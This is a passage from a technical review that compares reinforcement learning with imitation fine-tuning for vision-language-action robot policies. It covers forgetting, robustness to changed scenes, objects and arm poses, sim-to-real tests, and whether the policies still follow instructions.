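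Two remedies helped, each in a different setting. Both penalize KL divergence from the pretrained policy, one on stored states from pretraining and the other on states that the current policy visits. With the penalty on stored states, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. The other penalty failed in this test because it kept the policy close to its old behavior in the first two stages, where that behavior was useless, and had no effect on the last two until the robot reached them.

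In the computer game NetHack, the penalty on current situations worked best. The pretrained policy imitated a strong game-playing program and was already fairly good at the start, but it rarely got past the first level. Plain fine-tuning made it worse, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. However, the penalty did not reliably preserve the policy's ability to solve a puzzle deeper in the game, whereas replaying stored situations did.

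In these experiments, forgetting persisted at every network size, but Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters, or methods such as LoRA that train only selected weights. Their results therefore don't contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that a large VLA with LoRA can do without protection against forgetting.

The difference between the two penalties also matters for VLAs. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) trained OpenVLA with PPO and LoRA. They added a penalty, computed on scenes from the RL attempts, for KL divergence from a copy that had learned from 2,000 demonstrations. After a million simulated steps, the policy succeeded on 93% of attempts under training conditions, versus 75% for plain PPO. Plain PPO reached 92% after two million steps, so the penalty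 mainly saved training time. However, Poyarkov and colleagues recall that an earlier agent pretrained on videos collapsed during RL when its developers removed a similar penalty.

The experiments covered only pick-and-place tasks. By the reasoning of Wołczyk and colleagues, a penalty computed on scenes of objects and plates would do little to protect the skill of opening a drawer, because those scenes contain no drawers.

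A policy can also keep a skill in familiar scenes but lose it in slightly different ones. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained π0 by imitation on each LIBERO suite in sequence, with 1,000 stored time steps per task. Under the usual test conditions, forgetting, measured by NBT, was between −3.6 and 2.6 points. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes lighting, camera positions, wording and other details, the same checkpoints had an NBT of 40 points on the spatial suite, 48 on object, 42 on goal and 16 on long-horizon. Success on a task often fell to about zero after the policy had learned one or two more tasks.

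Ruiz and colleagues' analysis of the network suggests that the policy still encoded the object's position in the altered scenes. A simple linear model trained on such scenes could recover the position from the policy's internal features, but one trained on familiar scenes could not. They conclude that the features had shifted and no longer matched those the rest of the policy had learned to use.

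This result came from imitation learning with replay, so it doesn't show that RL causes the same hidden loss. Hu and colleagues changed the camera or the lighting from one task to the next, which is different from testing a learned task under new conditions. Their low negative backward transfer (NBT) is good evidence that the policy still works under the conditions it practiced in, but weaker evidence that it is as robust as before.

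### Leaving the pretrained model alone

The surest way to avoid damaging the pretrained weights is to freeze them. Several methods do this with a VLA and use RL to train a small module beside it, which either adds a correction to the VLA's action or chooses the noise from which a diffusion policy starts.

In *RL Token*, researchers at the company Physical Intelligence applied the idea to tasks that need millimetre precision, such as driving a screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable. A small transformer compresses the internal features of the frozen π0.6 model into one vector, the RL token. A small network called the actor receives this token, readings from the robot and the VLA's proposed action chunk $\tilde{a}$, and it outputs a revised chunk $a$. It learns to minimize

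$$-\,Q(x,a)+\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde{a}\rVert^2,$$

where $Q$ is a critic's estimate of future reward in situation $x$. The second term keeps the revision close to the proposal, and removing it caused the largest drop in performance of any change the team tried.

After at most five hours of robot data per task, success on the hardest stage of the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. In the Ethernet task, half of the robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. Steering the VLA through its starting noise achieved a similar success rate on that task but a much smaller gain in speed. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to steering's closer tie to the base model, which makes training stable but limits improvement.

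Freezing the weights protects the VLA only from that point on. Before that, the team fine-tuned π0.6 by imitation on one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task, which can cause forgetting, as any imitation fine-tuning can. During training, a person decided when the small actor should take over from the VLA. To automate the handover, the team proposes a short final round of fine-tuning that teaches the VLA to predict it, which would change the pretrained weights again.

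Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* by training a small, separate recurrent network to choose the controller. The frozen VLA acts by default. The network monitors the attempt, gives control to an RL-trained specialist for picking up or placing an object, and then returns control to the VLA. Each switch takes effect at the next action, and the system discards the previous controller's remaining planned actions. When the researchers made the switch wait until the end of the current action chunk, success fell from 91.5% to 86.2%.

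On a physical robot that had to pick up a connector and plug it in, the combined system succeeded in 23 of 35 attempts, and the VLA alone in 3. In simulation, they compared the two on the same starting conditions, using a small VLA called SmolVLA and the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus:

| Suite | Attempts | Solved by the VLA alone | Newly solved with specialists | Newly failed with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
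| Object | 2,357 | 1,041 | 226 | 137 |
| Long-horizon (three tasks) | 570 | 122 | 41 | 18 |
| Spatial | 2,274 | 915 | 172 | 92 |

The combined system failed on 10% to 15% of the attempts that the VLA alone had completed. Some of these failures may be due to chance, but a specialist that takes over at the wrong moment can also ruin an attempt that was going well. Freezing the weights therefore guarantees that the VLA itself forgets nothing, but not that the robot will still succeed wherever it used to.

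The base model doesn't improve either. One existing method, Probe-Learn-Distill, can transfer what its small module has learned back into the VLA, but it uses supervised fine-tuning, which brings back the risk of forgetting. A pickup specialist can serve many objects, but it works with only one VLA, and every new kind of movement needs its own specialist. The gains also depended on the VLA. With π0, the specialist added two successes in 100 attempts on the object suite and lost one success in 30 attempts on the long-horizon tasks.

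## Which policies cope better with new objects, scenes and starting positions?

RL policies usually succeed more often than imitation policies when objects, scenes or starting positions change, partly because they are better at the task itself. RL made OpenVLA much more robust to new arm poses and moved objects, but no more robust to changes in appearance. Results for other models are less consistent.

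### Fifteen changes to one task

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of this kind. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a yellow plate. During training, there were 16 possible objects and 16 table designs, the object and plate started at random positions within a rectangle, and the arm always started in the same pose.

For imitation, the team trained OpenVLA to convergence on sets of a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations, generated by a motion planner (a program that computes a path for the arm). Success stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, both in the trained conditions and with unseen objects and tables, so the team used the policy trained on 16,000 for the comparison. The RL policy was warmed up on 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO for about 42 hours on one GPU.

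The table gives success rates under all 15 changes, averaged over three seeds. Each ratio is a policy's success rate divided by its success rate in the conditions it was trained in.

| Change | Imitation (%) | RL (%) | Imitation: ratio | RL: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained conditions) | 78.1 | 93.8 | | |
| **Appearance** | | | | |
| Unseen table | 71.9 | 84.4 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Weak texture over objects and arm | 71.9 | 83.3 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
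| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Weak texture over the whole image | 70.8 | 85.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| **Objects and wording** | | | | |
| Unseen object | 45.3 | 71.4 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Unseen plate or container | 61.5 | 75.0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| New phrasing of the instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
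| Extra container as a distraction | 67.2 | 81.2 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Choice of two familiar objects | 61.5 | 75.0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Choice of two unseen objects | 29.7 | 57.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Choice of two unseen containers | 45.8 | 59.9 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| **Movement** | | | | |
| Object and plate outside the training area | 56.8 | 80.7 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| New arm pose | 33.9 | 79.7 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

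RL did better in every row, including the first. Liu and colleagues write that the two methods performed similarly in the trained conditions, but the gap in their results was 15.7 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points for each policy.

The ratios correct for this difference. Averaged over the five changes in appearance, both policies kept 82% of their normal success. RL led by 7 to 16 points under these changes, which was no more than its lead in the trained conditions except in one row, where it was half a point larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a policy visually robust beyond the variety it saw in training, which here was 16 tables.

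When objects or wording changed, the imitation policy kept 69% of its normal success and the RL policy kept 78%. Most of the difference comes from unseen objects. With these, the imitation policy gripped the right object in 81.8% of attempts but completed the task in only 45.3%, while the RL policy gripped it in 87.5% and completed the task in 71.4%. In recordings, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding, and then stalled. Liu and colleagues think that trial and error taught the RL policy a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object.

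The gap was widest for movement, where the imitation policy kept 51% of its normal success and the RL policy 83%.

### Why changes in movement separate the two methods

The usual explanation is that an imitation policy's errors compound, since each mistake can lead it further from the scenes in the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell that puts a limit on the damage. Let the cost $J$ be the expected number of steps at which a policy does the wrong thing, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the imitation policy errs in scenes the expert passes through. Over an attempt of $T$ steps,

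$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

Attempts in this benchmark last 80 steps, so with an error rate of 1%, the policy makes an average of 0.8 mistakes per attempt along the expert's path. If each mistake could ruin up to 80 steps, the policy could lose an average of 0.8 × 80 = 64 steps per attempt. If it always recovered within five steps, it would lose at most about 4.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the mistakes come early and the policy never recovers. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, a policy that never recovered would complete 45% of its attempts without a mistake and would average about 25 steps off course across all attempts. That is still far more than the 0.8 steps it would average if each mistake affected only one step.

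RL policies practice in the situations their own mistakes create, so they can learn to recover. Liu and colleagues found that during training, the RL policy's attempts covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles, while the imitation policy's attempts stayed near the planner's paths. In recordings, the RL policy tried again after a missed grasp, but the imitation policy carried on despite the error.

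This explanation fits the differences among the three groups of changes. An unseen table changes the camera image but not the movement the arm has to make. A new arm pose takes the policy off the demonstrated paths at the first step, and moving the object does so at the fifth step. The effect also lasts beyond the first mistake. Among attempts in which it gripped the right object, the imitation policy completed 85% in the trained conditions but only 52% when the arm started in a new pose. The RL policy completed 96% and 87%.

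However, the experiment does not separate the effect of practicing in these situations from the effect of the reward. Other evidence suggests that the practice data help by themselves. *SimVLA* (2026) describes a policy for mobile robots that was first trained on planner-made demonstrations in simulation. The policy then collected 22,000 trajectories of its own in varied simulated homes. Further training on a mixture of these and the planner's demonstrations made it more robust in real environments it had not seen.

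Liu and colleagues also recorded every demonstration from a single starting pose. Demonstrations from many poses would have given the imitation policy some of the experience that the RL policy gained by accident, and might have narrowed the gap.

### A stronger imitation policy

Poyarkov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same code, model and tests. Their RL results closely matched the original, but their imitation policy did better than the published one after training on 2,000 demonstrations for 7,500 steps, instead of 16,000 demonstrations for 60,000 steps. Imitation could therefore do better than the level at which more data had stopped helping. The longer training may have fitted the original policy too closely to patterns in the planner's demonstrations.

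The table gives average success rates in percent, with the 15 changes in the same three groups. For the KL row, the team penalized divergence from the imitation policy. For the row below it, they added an imitation loss on the stored demonstrations. Both terms faded to zero after 300,000 steps of practice.

| Training | Trained conditions | Appearance | Objects and wording | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
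| Imitation | 82 | 74 | 60 | 46 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75 | 65 | 62 | 67 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92 | 76 | 75 | 82 |
| Full imitation, then PPO, 1 million steps | 87 | 78 | 69 | 51 |
| PPO with KL penalty, 1 million steps | 93 | 76 | 76 | 79 |
| PPO with imitation loss, 1 million steps | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 |

Against this stronger baseline, RL's lead under changed appearance shrank to 2 points, and the imitation policy kept a larger share of its normal success (90%, compared with 83% for RL). RL's lead in movement remained at 36 points. The reproduction therefore supports both halves of the original finding, but it is not a fully independent test because it used the same simulated task.

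The most surprising row is full imitation followed by PPO. This policy started far ahead of plain PPO and, after a million steps, still led in everything except movement, where it scored 51% against 67%, only 5 points above imitation alone. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that once the LoRA weights closely fit the demonstrations, RL has difficulty changing how the policy moves. A long imitation phase before RL may therefore reduce the robustness gained from RL.

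The two guided versions avoided this problem by starting from the lightly trained warm-up policy and using the demonstrations only as an early influence. The KL penalty reduced the practice needed by as much under changed conditions as under the trained ones, and the imitation loss did nearly as well. The strength of the penalty mattered. When it was one sixth as strong, average success under changed conditions was 52%, compared with 64% for plain PPO. Chance differences between runs probably explain part of that result, since a weak penalty should not do worse than none and the team ran some settings only once.

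These results also weaken the objection that RL did better only because it had more data. In the original study, 64,000 demonstrations contained about 1.26 million steps, so the 16,000 used for the comparison contained roughly 315,000 steps. RL overtook that imitation policy on unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 steps of practice, a similar amount, and giving imitation four times as many demonstrations did not help it. In the reproduction, plain PPO needed longer. After a million steps, its average under changed conditions was only 2 points above imitation's, the net result of a 21-point lead in movement and a 9-point deficit in appearance. RL needs more practice to become the better policy overall, but its advantage in movement appears early.

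Planner-made demonstrations are a more serious limitation. They follow similar paths and contain pauses. Liu and colleagues deleted about a third of the recorded steps, in which the arm barely moved, because a policy trained on them often got stuck. People vary their movements more, so human demonstrations might produce a more robust imitation policy.

### A different model, with smaller gains

Chen and colleagues ran nearly the same tests on the flow-matching models π0 and π0.5. They trained each model by imitation on 16,384 planner-made episodes, then froze the vision-language part and trained the action-generating part with PPO. The table shows π0.5's success rates in percent, with the ratio to its success rate under the trained conditions in brackets. The RL versions differ in whether the size of the exploration noise is fixed or learned.

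| Conditions | Imitation | RL, fixed noise | RL, learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40.1 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Changed appearance | 40.2 (1.00) | 68.0 (0.75) | 69.9 (0.78) |
| Changed objects and distractions | 16.6 (0.41) | 34.5 (0.38) | 35.5 (0.40) |
| Changed movement | 22.4 (0.56) | 45.4 (0.50) | 54.9 (0.61) |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, RL raised success in every condition, but by less under changed appearance than in the trained conditions. With fixed noise, the relative increase was 69% under changed appearance and 127% in the trained conditions. With learned noise, it was 74% and 124%. The increases they report, 73.9% under changed appearance and 126.7% in the trained conditions, come from different versions of RL, the first from learned noise and the second from fixed noise.

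Chen and colleagues think this happened because they froze the vision-language part, so training could not change how the policy processes images. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues applied LoRA throughout OpenVLA, including its vision encoders, and RL did not help their policy keep more of its success when appearance changed either.

The movement results are harder to reconcile. RL raised OpenVLA's ratio from 0.51 to 0.83 but hardly changed π0.5's. Two differences could explain this. The first is that Chen and colleagues started RL from a policy that had imitated thousands of planner episodes, and Poyarkov and colleagues found poor movement robustness when they started RL from a full imitation policy. The second is that π0.5 carried out five actions for each camera image and OpenVLA only one, so π0.5 would react later when an object moved. Details of the RL method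 also made a large difference. When the object moved during an attempt, π0.5 succeeded 54.7% of the time with learned noise and 36.2% with fixed noise.

This also compares one policy before and after RL. The imitation policy succeeded in only 40% of attempts under the conditions it was trained on, about half OpenVLA's rate, so more imitation learning might have improved it considerably.

A second test used CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot has to complete five tasks in a row. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 in three scenes and tested it in a fourth, which had different textures, lighting and layout. RL raised the share of completed sequences from 61.3% to 79.1%. A policy trained with RL in the fourth scene itself reached 87.0%, so RL in the other three scenes achieved about two thirds of the gain from training in the fourth. They also trained on 45 tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and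 tested on five others, where RL did not consistently improve performance.

### Moved cameras and noisy images

A new table is a mild visual change for a policy that has already practiced on 16 tables. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, tested harder changes. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 by imitation on LIBERO's spatial suite, continued with PPO, and then ran the policies on 1,662 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus. They also tried altering only the critic's images during RL training. The table shows the policies' success rates in percent.

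| Change | π0.5: imitation | π0.5: RL | π0.5: RL, altered critic images | GR00T: imitation | GR00T: RL | GR00T: RL, altered critic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 93.2 | 98.0 | 42.0 | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| Background textures | 89.2 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 41.2 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Lighting | 83.6 | 95.9 | 96.9 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 92.5 |
| Object layout | 80.8 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 24.2 | 62.3 | 77.1 |
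| Camera position | 17.0 | 45.7 | 55.1 | 14.6 | 39.4 | 58.8 |
| Sensor noise | 12.8 | 40.7 | 67.8 | 23.4 | 50.4 | 58.4 |
| Average of the five changes | 56.7 | 73.9 | 81.7 | 27.0 | 66.0 | 76.0 |

Here RL did make π0.5 more robust to some visual changes. With a moved camera, the policy kept 22% of its normal success after imitation and 49% after RL. With sensor noise, the share rose from 16% to 44%. GR00T showed no such pattern. It kept 35% after imitation and 41% after RL with a moved camera, and 56% and 53% with noise. These ratios are rough, because the imitation version of π0.5 did better with new background textures than in the standard test, which suggests that the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty.

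The vision-language part of π0.5 stayed frozen during RL, so its visual processing can't have improved, but the policy may have learned to act better on a distorted view. A moved camera makes the policy wrongly estimate where objects are, and a policy that can correct a missed reach will lose less from this. If so, visual robustness and robustness in movement are less separate than the grouping of the tests implies. However, Pan and colleagues found almost no gain from RL in altered LIBERO-Plus scenes, and a loss when the reward was sparse.

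For π0.5, Grooten and Vanschoren altered the critic's images by blending them half-and-half with random photographs. Blending did not raise GR00T's average, so for that model they shifted the images by up to 10 pixels instead. They chose between these options using the same tests that the table reports, so the gains of 7.8 and 10.0 points are probably somewhat too high. They also trained each version only once.

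Success fell to almost zero when the policy received altered images as well as the critic. Grooten and Vanschoren think the altered images made the policy produce too many bad actions, so PPO clipped too many of its updates. Another reason is that the policy chose its actions from clean images, but the update computed their probabilities from altered ones. This moved PPO's probability ratio away from 1 even before the update had changed the policy. Altering only the critic's images avoids this, because the critic affects the policy only through its estimate of how good each action was.

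RL also did better in two other simulated studies, with qualifications. *RobustVLA* (2025) rotated the camera images and added noise to the robot's actions. Its RL method succeeded in 82.1% of attempts, compared with 69.5% for the best imitation policy, OpenVLA-OFT. The original OpenVLA, also an imitation policy, succeeded in 10.8%, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice between RL and imitation.

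*VLA-RFT* (2025) compared a policy before and after RL in a simulator learned from data. RL added more than 6 points when the goal moved or several changes were combined, but less when the robot's starting state changed. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order. There was probably less for RL to correct in *VLA-RFT* because its starting states differed only in the gripper's height and horizontal offset, whereas Liu and colleagues varied every joint of the arm.

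### Tests on physical robots

A few teams have compared the methods on real arms, but all of them ran the RL training in simulation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, used a Franka arm and four tasks. They trained a policy by imitation on 20 to 50 human demonstrations of a task and 1,000 simulated ones. They then trained it with PPO in simulation, with an added imitation loss on the human demonstrations. The table shows success rates on the physical robot in percent.

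| Policy and task | Human demonstrations only | Plus simulated demonstrations | Plus RL in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, pick and place | 71.9 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| π0.5, push the named cube | 0.0 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| π0.5, open a drawer | 0.0 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 35.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| π0.5, average | 26.7 | 45.9 | 66.1 |
| OpenVLA, average | 9.1 | 40.0 | 64.0 |

Each drawer score comes from 20 attempts, and the gap between 13 successes and 2 at opening the drawer is too large to attribute to chance. The difference between 81.3% and 68.8% at pick and place could be chance, since each method had only 64 attempts.

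Pick and place was a sensible choice for the robustness test because the three versions of π0.5 started with similar success rates. Shi and colleagues replaced the objects with new kinds, and separately moved the gripper's starting position by 5 centimetres and turned it by 30 degrees. The policy trained only on human demonstrations got much worse under both changes. Adding simulated demonstrations helped, and the RL policy had the highest success and the smallest drops. These results agree with those of Liu and colleagues on new objects and poses, and they weaken the objection that imitation failed only because planners made the demonstrations. However, the team used only 50 human demonstrations and trained only one policy per method.

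They also tested whether RL did better because it had better data. For the drawer-opening task, they trained imitation on 160,000 simulated steps recorded from a policy already trained with RL, about as many as the RL run used in total. Imitation's success rose from 10% to 20%, compared with 65% for RL. The compounding-error argument would predict this, because a skilled policy makes few of the mistakes a learner makes, so its recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. On pick and place, a policy that imitated an RL expert's trajectories did much better, reaching 75%, which is too close to RL's 81.3% to tell them apart.

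The policy still depended on human demonstrations, succeeding in only 6.3% of attempts on the physical robot when the team left them out of both stages. Removing them from the RL stage alone also lowered success substantially. The robust policy therefore came from combining RL and imitation, and the study doesn't show that a policy trained only by simulated RL would work with a real camera.

Chen and colleagues trained a policy without real demonstrations, using a simulator with near-photographic images. After imitating 20 trajectories made by a planner, the policy could not do a pick-and-place task on a physical arm, but after RL in simulation it succeeded in 40% of attempts.

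In the largest real-robot comparison, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 attempts with two-armed robots. They trained policies entirely in simulation, then varied the real backgrounds, lighting, objects, distractors and positions. They conclude that policies fine-tuned with RL coped better with new objects and disturbances than policies trained only by imitation. They used GRPO, so the advantage does not depend on PPO.

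Their results also show that RL's advantage grew when the simulated scenes varied during training. Varying the table's height and the camera's position helped more than varying textures and lighting, probably because the policy then has to connect what it sees with how far it has to move. Changing the scene at every step worked better than changing it once per attempt.

Most of these comparisons are between RL and ordinary imitation, although more robust forms of imitation exist. RETAIN, the weight-averaging method, also raised success in changed scenes on a physical robot, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested it.

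None of these teams did the RL itself on a physical robot, either. That has become much more practical. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VLAs with RL on real robots and recorded 30 successes in 30 attempts on every task, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. A perfect score on a practiced task doesn't show how the policy would handle a new object or starting pose. But with training this fast, a team could give RL and imitation the same amount of time on the same robot, then test both with the changes that Liu and colleagues made in simulation.

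## Does the fine-tuned policy still follow instructions?

A policy fine-tuned by imitation on a narrow set of demonstrations often no longer follows instructions. It tends to repeat the task it practiced even when given a different instruction. Such a policy lacks language grounding, the ability to act on the instruction rather than on cues in the scene. Imitation can preserve grounding if the trainer varies the demonstrations or protects parts of the network. Whether RL preserves it better is largely untested, because the few direct comparisons cover only newly phrased instructions and a choice between two objects.

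### Why a high success rate can hide the problem

Imitation doesn't teach grounding if each training scene always comes with the same instruction. For a policy that uses both the image $o$ and the instruction $\ell$, the lowest possible imitation loss is the entropy $H(a\mid o,\ell)$, which measures how much the demonstrator's action $a$ still varies for a given image and instruction. For a policy that ignores the instruction, it is $H(a\mid o)$. The gain from reading the instruction is the difference,

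$$I(a;\ell\mid o) = H(a\mid o) - H(a\mid o,\ell).$$

Suppose two cups stand on a table, and half the demonstrations take the left one and half the right. A policy that ignores the instruction has to guess, which adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to its loss when the two paths divide. If every demonstration takes the cup on the right, ignoring the instruction adds no loss, so training doesn't push the policy to use it.

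A standard LIBERO test repeats the training scenes with their training instructions, so it can't show whether a policy follows the instruction or only recognizes the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 still succeeded on 43.4% of attempts in the object suite, but on only 2.2% in the goal suite. The ten goal tasks share one scene, and *LangForce* (2026) describes such scenes as inherently ambiguous, because the image alone doesn't show which task to do.

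Larger robot datasets may not help much. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

### Changing the instruction

Researchers test grounding by changing the instruction and leaving the scene alone. The tests differ in how much they reveal:

| Change to the instruction | Sign that the policy ignores it |
|---|---|
| Blank or nonsense text | Success stays the same |
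| Same task in new words | None, since steady success fits both understanding and ignoring |
| A different task in the same scene | The policy does the old task |
| An object never named in fine-tuning | The policy takes the old object |

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the first three in *LIBERO-Plus*. For the rewording test, a language model added irrelevant remarks to LIBERO's instructions or replaced the names of things with descriptions, so that a plate became a "flat surface used for holding food". Success fell by an average of 25 points across ten policies, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change they tested. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

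Further tests showed that OpenVLA-OFT did not understand instructions as well as it had seemed to. With a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on the object suite. When the instruction named a different grocery item in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero. For example, a policy that had learned to fetch the butter still fetched it when the instruction named the tomato sauce. OpenVLA-OFT also did best on the reworded tasks that it could manage without the instruction. In the final version of the benchmark, it succeeded on 99.0% of the reworded object tasks and 53.2% of the reworded goal tasks.

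Unlike some other policies, the original OpenVLA used the instruction but depended on its exact phrasing, since its score fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the instruction was reworded.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, policies similarly moved along nearly the same path when the instruction was replaced with a string of random letters, and they reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the experimenters had removed it. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when given one instruction to do both.

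The benchmark's scores for a new task in a familiar scene were close to zero. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) lists π0 at 0% in all four suites and π0.5 at 1% or 2%. These scores exaggerate the failure because the evaluation code was faulty. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), the code took the instruction from the name of the task file, which still contained the original wording, but checked success against the new task. *Faster and Better?* (2026) gives an example in which the policy was instructed to turn on the stove but the check required the stove to be off, so even a policy that followed the instruction perfectly would have failed.

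The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) cites a re-evaluation with the correct instructions, in which π0.5 averaged 26% on the new tasks. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports 11% for π0.5 on the object suite. A scripted program given the objects' positions reached 90%, so the tasks were feasible. The grounding failure is therefore real, but less complete than the original scores suggested. Policies also received the original wording in LIBERO-PRO's rewording tests, so those scores don't measure robustness to rewording.

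LIBERO-Plus also had a fault, with milder effects. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that the benchmark's evaluation code added stray text to 8,493 of the 10,030 instructions, the same as the number of tests outside the language category. Removing the text changed the scores of policies built on vision-language models by at most 1.4 points. *Faster and Better?* found that the benchmark sometimes gave the policy a prompt meant for the language model that reworded the instructions, which could have lowered some of the rewording scores.

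Imitation can produce better grounding when the demonstrations break the link between scene and task. Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 simulated demonstrations from LIBERO's originals. They moved and turned the objects and fixtures, set tasks in other rooms and on other tables, and used 20 paraphrases of each instruction. Their policy, with only 0.21 billion parameters, succeeded on 52% of the new tasks in familiar scenes, twice π0.5's corrected score. The data may not explain all of this result, because the policy also receives an explicit list of the objects and their positions. The team trained the policy only once.

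### Lock-in after a small set of demonstrations

Most users can't generate 132,610 demonstrations. Huang and colleagues studied the more common case, in which someone adapts a general policy with about a hundred demonstrations of one task. They call a policy steerable if a new instruction can redirect a skill it has learned, and they call the loss of steerability lock-in. In concept lock-in, the policy keeps acting on the object it was trained with; for example, it picks up bread when asked for an apple. In spatial lock-in, it keeps going to the same place; for example, it reaches for the right cup when asked for the left one.

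They fine-tuned π0.5 on four simulated tasks and four on a physical Franka arm. Seven of the eight tasks tested lock-in. In each of those seven, the demonstrations used a single instruction, and the test instruction differed only in the object or place it named.

Their remedy, DeLock, has two parts. The first is the penalty that keeps the vision encoder near its pretrained weights, which also helped when objects moved. The second, contrastive prompt guidance, works while the robot is running and needs no further training. At each denoising step, the policy computes its output twice, once for the trained instruction and once for the new one. The robot then uses

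$$v = v_{\text{old}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $w=1$, this is the policy's ordinary response to the new instruction. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference between the two responses. Suppose the trained instruction gives a sideways movement of 1.0 to the right, and the new instruction, "put left cup to box", gives 0.8 to the right. The policy is still going the wrong way, but the new instruction has moved it slightly left. With $w=6$, the result is $1.0 + 6\times(-0.2) = -0.2$, a movement to the left.

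The table shows successes in 20 attempts with the new instruction. RETAIN is the method that averages the old and new weights.

| Trained instruction → new instruction | RETAIN | Penalty only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green mug → red or blue mug (simulated) | 0 | 17 | 9 | 19 |
| Blue block on green → green block on blue | 6 | 18 | 7 | 19 |
| Bread → apple or carrot | 3 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
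| Lower microwave → upper microwave (simulated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Left plate → right plate (simulated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Right cup → left cup | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Door with banana label → door with apple label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

RETAIN had learned the skills, since it succeeded on at least 16 of 20 attempts at every task with the trained instruction. But it couldn't redirect them when the instruction changed. This limits how far we can generalize the good results that Yadav and colleagues reported for weight averaging, which came from tests on changed scenes and old skills.

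The penalty alone was nearly enough when the new instruction named a different object. For the block task, Huang and colleagues looked at which parts of the image the network linked to the instruction's words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still linked the words to the blue block, whatever the instruction asked for, but with the full method it linked them to the block the instruction named.

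The policy needed both the penalty and guidance to follow instructions that changed the place. Guidance can only amplify a difference that the network still detects, and without the penalty, apparently too little of that difference remained. Freezing the encoder entirely and adding guidance did worse than the full method on all seven tasks.

It is less clear that fine-tuning destroyed an ability to follow spatial instructions, because the team did not report how the base policy handled them. The closest comparison is a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. It succeeded on 18 of 20 attempts with the new block instruction and 18 of 20 with the new food, but on only 11 with the left cup and 0 with the labeled door. With the trained instructions for the cup and door tasks, it succeeded on only 8 and 0. The base policy may therefore have been weak at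 telling left from right before fine-tuning.

The guidance also needs a known trained instruction to push away from, and a policy trained on hundreds of tasks has no simple equivalent. In scenes with two plates or two cups, pushing away from the trained target might also lead the robot to the other one by elimination. But when the team replaced "right" with the meaningless "write", the robot went back to the left plate, so the guidance depended on what the instruction meant.

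### Writing actions as text

Some of the forgetting happens earlier, when a vision-language model first learns to control a robot. Developers usually give the model an unfamiliar output, either rare tokens that stand for movements or a new action head with random weights, and then update all the model's weights. *Actions as Language* argues that this combination overwrites what the model learned from the internet. Imitation training makes the largest updates when the model gives the target output a low probability, and the probability of a rare token in place of a number is very low.

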